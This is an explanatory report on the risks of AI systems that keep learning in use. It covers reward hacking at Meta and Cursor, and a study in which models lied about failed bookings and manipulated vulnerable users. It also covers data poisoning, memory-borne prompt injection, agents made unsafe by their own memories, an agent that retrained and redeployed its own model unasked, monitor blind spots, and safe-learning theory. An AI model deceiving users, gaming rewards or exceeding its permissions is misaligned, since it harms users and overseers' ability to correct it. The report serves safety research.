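The farewells are a case of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Safety scores also fell in both trained versions, and users rarely reward a refusal, even a justified one. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% gain means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

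### From flattery to manipulation

Repeated farewells are harmless, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for harmful behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. The conversations started from 128,000 prompts and covered therapy-like talk, travel bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions.

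Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and the model told them the booking had succeeded. In the therapy setting, it encouraged drug use or violence in people who wanted encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such answers, the model still identified them from hints about their character and behaved properly with everybody else. Good average behaviour doesn't protect these users, because a model that can tell the groups apart gets the most approval by treating them differently.

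Williams and colleagues found that adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations reduced it more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and began talking people out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the originals, and showed none when 2% of users were vulnerable.

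The study used simulated users and 2024 models, the largest with 27 billion weights, so it shows what this kind of training can do but not how often it happens in products. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users in the risky-advice setting were unrealistic, but argue that the 2% result makes realism matter less, since a few real people probably do react this way.

More recent work questions how much sycophancy comes from approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. After learning from example answers, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they would be after later training on preferences between answers. That later training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Evidence about earlier stages conflicts. According to *Locating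 Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one team found sycophancy in models trained only on raw text, but another could not reproduce this on OpenAI's models.

The effect of learning from approval may depend heavily on who gives it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. They measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. The overall gap was small, between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for whichever answer it likes, and −2.3 points in a collection from annotators in five countries that was designed to capture diverse values. Arena voters are probably the best match for people who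 press thumbs-up in ChatGPT, because they are choosing for themselves.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps to reconcile these results by proving that training on a reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among high-scoring answers. That condition may hold for approval from some groups of people but not others. On this evidence, training on user approval doesn't always increase sycophancy, but the Meta experiment shows that adding user approval to the reward can quickly change a deployed chatbot in ways nobody intended.

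### A product that retrains every few hours

Cursor's coding assistant learns rapidly from users' live reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the company's code-completion model already handled over 400 million requests a day and was trained on which suggestions programmers accepted. Every few hours, Cursor also updates its Composer model by turning users' responses into rewards and adjusting the weights, then runs a set of tests before release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports modest gains, with users keeping 2.28% more of the model's edits and sending 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

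Cursor also reports two failures. The training process originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it never wrote. The rate of edits dropped sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

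Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users want working code and complain when they don't get it, so each failure becomes a bug report. This is plausible when code visibly breaks, but much less convincing when a security hole goes unnoticed for a year or a chatbot user is grateful for bad advice, because neither produces a complaint in time for the next update.

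### Hostile and unrepresentative data

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from conversation. Users sent it abuse, and within a day it was posting racist remarks, so Microsoft withdrew it. Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, which it did not explain in detail. Some of the worst posts came from users who told Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. The common claim that Tay learned hatred from the public is therefore only partly established.

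Deliberate poisoning means planting examples in training data to change what a model does later. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. Roughly the same number worked on models of very different sizes, even though the larger ones were trained on far more clean text. Gibberish is a mild harm, and dangerous behaviour may be harder to plant. Still, the result suggests that a large data set does not reliably dilute the effect of a few bad examples.

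Live feedback could be easier to distort because so few users give any. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, a million messages produce 1,000 hearts. A group that sent another 1,000 messages and put a heart on every reply would account for 0.1% of the traffic but half of the hearts. Han and colleagues acknowledge that some user feedback is adversarial. They tried filtering out examples that rewarded unsafe answers, saw little improvement, and relied on a separate safety reward. Williams and colleagues add that users might, even by accident, train a model to misbehave only with people who have a particular profile, which ordinary tests would be unlikely to catch.

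Some people distort the data to get a better result for themselves. A loan applicant may close a few credit accounts because the bank's model seems to favour that, without becoming more likely to repay. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a form of performative prediction, so retraining works under the same condition, that applicants' behaviour changes only a little with each new model.

Honest feedback can also mislead if it comes from an unusual group of users. At Meta, heart reactions were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and the most heavily trained version improved most in emotional conversations such as role-play and relationship support. People who wanted a correct fact and left without reacting had almost no influence on this feedback, though they used the same model afterwards.

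An agent can take in hostile material without being retrained. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which instructions hidden in an email or web page take control of an agent that reads it. If the agent saves those instructions to memory, the attack can continue after the session ends.

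## What happens when AI agents change their own memory, tools or weights?

An agent can pick up harmful habits even when nobody attacks it. It may save notes on what worked, write a small program to reuse, or retrain its own model, and each of these can change how it handles later, quite different tasks. Since 2025, researchers have studied this mainly by letting agents learn from a series of tasks and then testing whether they still behave safely.

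### The update cycle

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe the cycle in one line. Let θ stand for the parts of the agent that can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow (how the surrounding program arranges calls to the model). The agent attempts a task, which leaves a record τ of what it did, and receives feedback r from a user, an automatic test or its own assessment. An update rule f then gives

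next θ = f(θ, τ, r).

Designers usually choose f to make the agent better at its tasks. If the feedback doesn't measure safety, nothing in the rule protects it.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, divides an agent's update to its memory, tools or weights into three steps. The agent proposes changes, selects one, and saves it to lasting storage. It usually selects a change because it helped with a recent task, but that is poor evidence that the agent should apply it elsewhere.

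The hospital assistant's note that Dr Lee prefers no alerts after midnight is accurate and harmless. But if the assistant later condenses its notes into a rule that doctors prefer no alerts after midnight, it could withhold a warning about a patient Dr Lee has never met. Chen and colleagues argue that harmless information often becomes unsafe this way, when an agent reuses it for longer, more widely or with more authority than the original situation justified.

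### Experiments on four kinds of update

Shao and colleagues tested changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow separately. They call harmful drift of this kind "misevolution".

To study changes to weights, Shao and colleagues examined models that had trained themselves. In one method, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model trained on its own data was less safe afterwards, and when they repeated the training for 200 steps, testing every ten, safety declined gradually. They also tested an agent that had learned to operate a computer by practising the kinds of task it had recently failed. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

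The most striking result came from changing an agent's memory while its weights stayed the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, spend three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and writing down strategies that worked. They then asked it for harmful code with those strategies in its context. Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests on which it produced what the attacker wanted rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

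A second memory experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. A customer-service agent whose history links refunds with good ratings may offer a refund to somebody who hasn't asked for one. In a medical case where the user had been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, took shortcuts that went against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, while none of the models did so without memory.

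Harm from memory can also appear suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's safety held steady until round 60, then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The study tested only one model, on ten questions at a time, so the exact timing means little, but the result suggests that a single episode can be enough to make an agent unsafe.

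To test how safely agents make and use their own tools, Shao and colleagues gave them pairs of similar jobs. The first was harmless, such as unpacking an archive file, and the agent could create a tool for it. The second contained a trap, such as an archive designed to write files where it shouldn't. Across eight models, 65.5% of the runs were unsafe, either because the new tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. Agents were even worse at judging other people's code. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best of six models rejected only 7.3% of the samples.

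The workflow experiment used an automatic search to find the arrangement of model calls that solved the most coding problems. The winning arrangement generated three answers and combined them into one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though the arrangement looked harmless. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which in one example was working malicious code instead of a harmless mock-up.

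Simple remedies helped to varying degrees. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9% and cut successful attacks from 20.6% to 13.1%. A similar instruction reduced the average rate of harmful shortcuts in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. Asking agents to check outside code before using it had the largest effect, raising the best rejection rate for malicious samples to 69%. Extra safety training barely helped one self-trained model, whose share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%. Neither the memory instruction nor the extra training restored an agent's original level of safety.

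### Do the results hold up?

Shao and colleagues wrote the histories for the 40 cases by hand to have more control, and they report similar results from simulated conversations. Hand-written histories can still make a model unusually likely to take a shortcut. The 60% figure shows that leading models are susceptible, but it doesn't measure how often a deployed customer-service agent would go wrong.

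*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty with a larger set of constructed memories. It gave models a mixture of sound and subtly misleading notes on topics such as health and finance, then asked three rounds of related questions. GPT-4o gave unsafe advice 88.9% of the time in the first round and 91.7% in the third. When simulated users also praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution, the rate went from 87% to 94%. The planted memories therefore accounted for most of the unsafe advice, since the rate was already high before the agent saved anything of its own.

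*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, though it did not use planted memories. The researchers let agents build up memories from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them dangerous tasks. Unsafe behaviour increased in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models on three benchmarks. On a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, for example, GPT-4o's failures rose from 37 to 50 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17 to 23. These effects are consistent but smaller than the collapse in Shao and colleagues' coding agent.

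The content of the memories, rather than their length, evidently made the agent less careful. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In a version of the experiment where the agent kept adding to its memory, GPT-4o failed 51 of the browser tasks with its memories and 38 with the extra instructions, against 37 originally. Human annotators examined cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and traced most of them to advice on how to get a task done. An agent with many notes about completing tasks and none about declining them tends towards completing the next one.

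Adding memories of refusals restored some of the balance, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *SEABench*. Agents vary a good deal between runs, so comparing average safety before and after learning doesn't show that a particular agent's learning caused a particular failure. They paired each learning agent with an identical one that could not save changes, using three newer models in a simulated personal-assistant job. The learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their partners failed none.

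That zero is largely due to the method, because an automatic search had looked for tests that the non-learning agent would pass. Across all the test versions the search tried, the learning agents failed 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts (32%) and their non-learning partners 833 times (24%). Even these figures probably exaggerate the difference, since the search kept revising tests to make the learning agent fail. Learning also raised the share of the 720 tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2%, so an operator who monitored only task completion would have seen an improvement and missed the added failures.

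Harmless experience looks much less dangerous in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studies skills, the written procedures that an agent saves for reuse. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to install a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. Much later, somebody asks for the standard scripts and gets the leaking script too. Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on a mixture of malicious and ordinary tasks. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session where every request was innocent. The average rate of harm in the new session was 13.1% after the mixed tasks, but 1.5% when all the earlier tasks were harmless.

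This finding is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' because the two teams ended their tests with different kinds of request. Mao and colleagues used innocent requests, on which an agent normally does harm only if it has saved a harmful procedure. Zhao and colleagues used dangerous ones, so an agent could do harm simply because it had become less inclined to refuse. Harmless experience can weaken refusals without teaching the agent anything harmful to do unprompted. A little malicious experience can be enough to cause harm on innocent requests. In two combinations that Mao and colleagues examined more closely, harm in the new session rose from 16% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three, but only to 41.3% after nine.

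Most of these studies used a language model to judge whether a response was harmful. Mao and colleagues compared one such judge's decisions with those of human annotators on 450 records of agents at work. The judge agreed with the majority of three annotators 93.6% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. Errors by the judge are therefore unlikely to explain a drop of 45 percentage points, but they might matter for a change of three.

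In the longest of these experiments, Zhao and colleagues ran an agent built on Qwen3-32B for more than 800 steps of harmless web tasks. The share of its responses that were unsafe rose from about 52% to just over 55%, with no sign of recovery. An assistant in daily use could pass 800 steps fairly quickly, and nobody knows whether the share would then level off, keep rising or jump as it did in the refund simulation.

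### An agent that replaced its own model

In all these experiments, the researchers had built the agents to learn. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), by the AI security company Irregular, describes an agent that changed its own model without being told to. Irregular gave a coding agent a routine maintenance job on an application that was producing wrong answers. It told the agent to make the system handle users' requests correctly and did not mention training. The agent identified the model behind the application as the cause, retrained it and put the new version into service. The same model powered the agent, so future copies of the agent would also run on the new version.

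Irregular had set up the conditions that made this possible. The application had to translate plain requests into an invented query language, and at the start the model got every translation wrong. The agent had access to the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model. Agents proposed retraining more often when they had the weights and tools, and less often when the application's own code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the files suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole replacement.

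The experiment is better evidence of a gap in permissions than of a desire in agents to alter themselves. It is weak evidence of the latter because retraining is a reasonable way to fix a model that has never seen the language it must write. An operator may have good reasons to let an agent train models and release software, yet never have decided that it may replace the model on which everything else runs. In further experiments, when an agent retrained a model, sensitive information stayed in the new version, which could later reproduce it without the original source. Retraining also removed a refusal that the model had previously learned. Both changes affected every service that used the model. Irregular recommends that operators decide in advance whether an agent may change the model at all, and that they evaluate and approve any new version separately.

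### Could an agent's values change?

The experiments above measured behaviour. Claims about whether an agent that learns for months would also acquire different goals are mostly forecasts. Subramani and co-authors discuss this question in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong. The main post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways an agent's goals could change.

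The first is that developers lose control over what a model generalises from its training. Before release, a company can choose training tasks carefully and remove those that reward bad conduct, but after release the agent learns from whatever work people give it. The post compares this with the way jobs change people, such as employees who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour. Part of this has already happened in experiments. Shao and colleagues' self-trained models became less safe without any explicitly harmful training data, and Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often. Nobody has yet shown the forecast effect, that months of paid work would give an agent lasting new goals.

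An agent might also revise its values by thinking about them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Some people, for example, start from ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who care mainly about total welfare. An agent told to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where the two conflict, and may resolve this by ranking one above the other. Developers sometimes encourage such reflection, as Anthropic does in its document on the values it wants its Claude models to hold. A learning agent could save its conclusions and act on them for months, whereas a chatbot without memory loses them when the conversation ends.

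This remains a forecast, and Subramani and co-authors acknowledge that several researchers disagree with them. The objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. Subramani and co-authors reply that planning already involves questioning smaller goals, so agents will have the habit of questioning goals. That is a fair reply, but they concede that it is less obvious whether agents would also question their most basic goals.

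Values might also spread from one copy of an agent to another. According to observations by the writer Adele Lopez that the post cites, this has already happened indirectly, when some chatbot personas persuaded users to share prompts that would recreate the same persona in other conversations. Direct spread of values, through a memory or weight updates that many copies share, is still a forecast. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) offers early evidence from simulations, in which groups of agents imitated each other's rule-breaking strategies once these succeeded. Irregular's experiment also shows how a shared model could carry one agent's change to all the others, though there it spread information and the loss of a refusal rather than values.

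Alex Mallen, another researcher the post cites, argues that worrying values are the most likely to spread, because a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to shape what later copies learn, unlike one that only wants to finish its task. The argument is plausible, but it applies only if some copy acquires such values.

### Updates that people can read

How dangerous these changes would be depends partly on how an agent stores what it learns. Subramani and co-authors distinguish readable updates, such as plain-language notes, from unreadable ones, such as most changes to weights. They also distinguish bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can make an agent arbitrarily different from the version its developers tested. They consider updates that are both unreadable and unbounded by far the most dangerous.

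Readable memory could make an agent easier to oversee than one with no memory. A monitor could inspect the agent's memory as well as its current actions. A filter could check what the agent retained from a conversation directly, without having to infer it from the conversation itself. If the agent's behaviour drifted, its operator could edit or delete the notes responsible.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Xie and colleagues gave models safety instructions and a tool for correcting their memories. In the third round of advice questions, the share of unsafe answers from one large Qwen model fell from 76.9% to 45.4% with the instructions alone, and to 16.7% with the tool as well. When the misleading memories described how to carry out tasks with software tools, the instructions and correction tool together only reduced failures from 83.1% to 70%.

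But a reviewer can read a note without noticing anything wrong with it. One memory in Zhao and colleagues' experiments advised the agent to "Focus on the main goal and avoid unnecessary distractions". This is sensible advice, but it also slightly encourages the agent to ignore hazards. In Mao and colleagues' study, a language model rated how legitimate the unsafe steps in saved skills would look to a reviewer, and the average was close to four out of five for most learning methods. Tools pose a similar problem. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read one model's reasoning before it acted. The monitor caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools. An agent's reasoning about calling a tool can show no sign that the tool leaks data. One agent, for example, had written a tool that removed private details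 only on request.

Text is also easy to copy. If everything an agent has learned sits in a few files, the agent or an outsider can start another copy without stealing the model's weights. Subramani and co-authors accept this drawback and still prefer text. They think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents with unreadable, unbounded updates, but they expect such agents to appear as open-source releases and perhaps inside the companies. Steven Byrnes argues that an AI could never invent whole new fields just by taking notes and would have to change its weights. If he is right, the agents put to the most ambitious uses will also be the hardest to inspect.

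Deleting a bad note may not undo its effects either. If the hospital assistant has already turned Dr Lee's preference into a general rule, and perhaps into a tool that sorts alerts, deleting the original note leaves these in place. Chen and colleagues point out that one success proves that an attack works, but proving that a repair works means checking everywhere the bad information might be used again. They found few studies that traced and repaired what an agent had built on a bad memory, or that tested the agent again after it had resumed learning.

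## Can a system learn without risking a catastrophe?

When harm cannot be undone, a system has to avoid the first mistake, but most machine learning systems improve by making mistakes. In a hospital, for example, deleting a bad note or restoring last week's version of an alarm does not help a patient who has already died. Theorists have found conditions under which a system can learn safely, but its safety then depends on whether those conditions hold in practice.

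### Why a good average is not enough

Theorists usually judge a learning system by its regret, which is how much worse it does in total than a reference policy (a rule that picks an action for each situation). They count the system as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, because the average regret per step then falls towards zero. A system with a regret of √T loses 100 points over 10,000 steps and 1,000 points over a million, so its total loss grows tenfold even though its average loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001 points per step. This standard is acceptable for a system that recommends films, but not for one where each lost point is a death.

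Suppose a system has a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Its chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. A 99% chance would require a risk of about one in a million per step.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes a system can recover from its mistakes. Some theorems assume a limit on the loss from any one action. Others assume that the system returns to its starting point after each attempt, or that it can get from any situation to any other.

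The assumption can also be implicit in the definition of regret. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with two unlabelled actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). If the agent can learn only by trying the actions, it can do no better than guess. Some definitions of regret compare the agent with the best it could do from its current state. Under these definitions, an agent in Hell has no further regret, because nothing it does there makes any difference.

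### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore let the agent ask for help. At each step it receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor to choose the action. The sepsis alarm, for example, could either decide whether to sound or ask a senior doctor.

Let μ be the chance that a step causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these numbers, and

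regret = mentor's product − agent's product,

with both products calculated on the same inputs. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret, rather than the average, to approach zero as T grows. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero, since otherwise it could simply ask every time.

The agent never observes μ. A hospital sees whether a patient died, but not how likely that was. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's answers, which have to carry over to similar cases. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation. If x is the current patient and x′ an earlier one, it requires

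|μ(x, mentor's action for x) − μ(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

In other words, treating this patient the way the doctor treated a very similar one adds little risk. The constant L is the most the risk can grow per unit of difference between the patients.

### When occasional questions fail

Even with local generalisation, asking the mentor occasional questions is not enough in general to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

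Their proof divides the range of inputs into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent cannot work out which is safe from what it knows about other sections. It has to guess in any section where it has never asked. Local generalisation limits the harm from a wrong guess, and the limit tightens as the sections get narrower. The proof therefore uses enough sections that the agent asks no questions in most of them, but few enough that wrong guesses remain harmful.

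Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. At least 9,000 sections get no question, so the agent guesses wrongly about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

### When occasional questions are enough

The mentor's policy in that example is extremely irregular, with 10,000 unrelated parts. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

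One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. Rules of the form "sound the alarm above a certain score" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule sounds the alarm for the lower of two scores but not the higher. The theorem requires a finite VC dimension and inputs that don't cluster too tightly. It also covers inputs chosen by an adversary, but only if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that threshold rules don't meet.

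The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, picks one at random in proportion to the weights, and considers that policy's action. At random times, it queries the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that would have chosen a different action, which makes mistakes rare. It also queries the mentor whenever the mentor has not yet chosen the proposed action for a sufficiently similar input, which limits the harm from each mistake.

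If a single number describes each patient, and we ignore constant and logarithmic factors, the theorem's rates imply roughly 100 mistakes in a million steps. Each mistake adds a risk of about 1 in 10,000, so the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe is about 1 percentage point higher than the mentor's. The agent asks roughly 100,000 questions, on about 10% of steps. Over a billion steps, the extra risk falls to about 0.1 percentage points, and the agent asks on about 3% of steps.

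A longer run is safer only because the algorithm is given the run's length, T, in advance and requires closer similarity when T is larger, so the theorem doesn't imply that an agent already in use becomes safer every day.

Simple policies are not enough without local generalisation. If any wrong action could be fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this can be impossible even for a policy class with finite VC dimension.

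### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model counts only survival and gives the agent and the mentor the same inputs. But a surgical robot's actions affect what it faces next. The 2025 paper covers this case, with infinitely many possible situations, no resets, and some situations from which there is no way back. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have received in a separate run from the same start. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, every step the agent spends there now counts against it.

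Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much as the mentor. An agent that strays into worse situations loses at most one unit of reward per step, so over T steps its reward regret is at most T + 1 times its catastrophe regret. With a catastrophe regret of 1% over a million steps, it loses at most about 10,000 units of reward out of a possible million. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so that an agent could eventually ask about every one.

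### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also uses a mentor but doesn't need a measure of similarity. The agent starts with a set of possible models of the world, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes more. It then keeps the most probable models, enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold β, such as 95%, and chooses the policy whose worst result across these models is best. If that policy could earn no reward, or if the mentor might do much better, the agent may let the mentor decide.

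Suppose E is some event that has never happened. Among the models is one that matches the real world exactly until E happens, after which all reward stops. Nothing the agent observes before E can favour the true model over this one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps taking the second model into account and so avoids causing E, although nobody has told it that E is bad. Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of the agent being the first to cause E is at most

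(1 − β) / w,

where w is the initial probability of the model in which E ends all reward. If w is one in a million, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β of 99.999999%.

The proof assumes that the collection contains the true model. The calculations are intractable for a collection rich enough to make this plausible. Cohen and Hutter also show that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, but not how soon. The theorem protects only against events that have never happened, so it is useful against new kinds of disaster but not against familiar harms, such as missing a septic patient.

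*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a reward of −L possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor when its expected reward falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of getting −999 forever is enough to trigger the handover.

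Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Ebtekar and Cohen show how quickly the agent catches up with its best mentor. It does nearly as well as that mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of T steps, or about 10,000 in a million if constants are ignored. A larger L protects against the first several occurrences of an event, not just the first. But the required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event, and a larger L makes the agent more cautious about everything.

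This agent is still not computable, and it avoids good surprises along with bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who then took control might be unable to stop the successor. That risk is less remote now that Irregular's maintenance agent has replaced the model it ran on.

### Learning without a mentor

A more common approach, constrained reinforcement learning, has the agent maximise reward while keeping a separate safety cost under a limit. Some versions assume that the agent knows from the start which actions are unsafe, while others require it to learn this. According to Plaut and colleagues, the two closest results of the second type assume that the agent starts with a policy known to keep the cost below the limit by some margin, regularly returns to a starting point, and can observe the safety costs.

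*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) explains that such methods generally also need a limit on how bad one step can be. Suppose the safety limit is an average harm of 5 per step, the known policy causes 3, and the worst possible policy causes 100. An agent could try unknown policies 2% of the time and still average less than 5. This works for harms like wear on a machine, but if one mistake could cause unlimited harm, no rate of experimenting would be low enough.

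Recent papers still count harm over repeated attempts. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) measures regret per attempt and relies on a safe starting policy. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits how many attempts contain an unsafe action, but doesn't rule such actions out. This can be a useful guarantee for a laboratory robot that can be reset, but in a hospital each attempt that contains an unsafe action could kill a patient.

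Liaw and Plaut instead study an agent that can always safely do nothing. It acts only on inputs fairly close to those it already handles well, and stops acting where experience has shown that acting does harm. They prove that its average regret approaches zero if inputs keep coming from one fixed source and similar inputs have similar results. If every input is very unfamiliar, no method can guarantee this. The sepsis alarm has no such safe option, because a patient can die if it stays silent.

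Caution can also prevent an agent from learning whether it still needs to be cautious. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) considers a controller that doesn't know whether its device is healthy or worn. Running a worn device uses up a limited heat allowance, and does so faster at higher power. In one numerical example, a healthy device earns 10,000 units over 10,000 rounds at full power, but at most 1,000 under a policy that would also be safe for a worn device. Over a million rounds, these figures become 1,000,000 and 10,000.

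The controller can find out which device it has only by running it, and every informative run would use up some of a worn device's allowance. The evidence it can safely collect is therefore limited, however long it waits. Saligrama proves that under a safety requirement that tightens as T grows, the lost reward grows in proportion to T. The result is better in a braking example, because braking as hard as possible is safe and informative, and the controller can do it repeatedly. Designers could usefully check whether a system has such safe experiments before letting it learn in use. If it has none, the missing information has to come from a mentor or from tests elsewhere.

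### Do the assumptions hold in practice?

The guarantees that rely on a mentor are only as good as the mentor. A mentor such as a doctor who has a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one. An agent that matched this doctor perfectly would have zero regret, but would still probably cause a catastrophe over those 10,000 steps.

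In the ask-for-help theorems, the mentor also answers before the agent has to act, and always gives the same answer to the same input. A doctor on a night shift might take ten minutes to reply, which is often acceptable for a sepsis alert but useless for a car about to hit someone. Liaw and Plaut add that providing a mentor for every deployed system could become impractical as the number of systems grows.

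Asking a mentor what to do is also safer than asking the mentor to veto bad plans. Cohen and Hutter note that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. But a mentor who takes over midway has to start from the situation the agent has created, like a surgeon taking over a half-finished operation. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study whether mentors can avoid catastrophe from such positions.

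Similarity is probably the weakest assumption in the ask-for-help theorems. The 2025 paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray measuring 3 and 3.1 millimetres, which usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure of similarity would have to treat the two spots as quite different. The agent needs correct distances, though it doesn't need to know the reasons for them. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. Even a good detector of unfamiliar charts would miss the unrecorded heart drug, so the agent would reuse last year's answers without asking.

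Experiments suggest that deciding when to ask for help is hard even with a reliable expert. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. Each agent had mastered its training tasks, then faced unfamiliar ones where it could ask an expert for help at a penalty. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a strategy trained directly on the test tasks. The experts were simulated, so the tests did not include slow or tired people.

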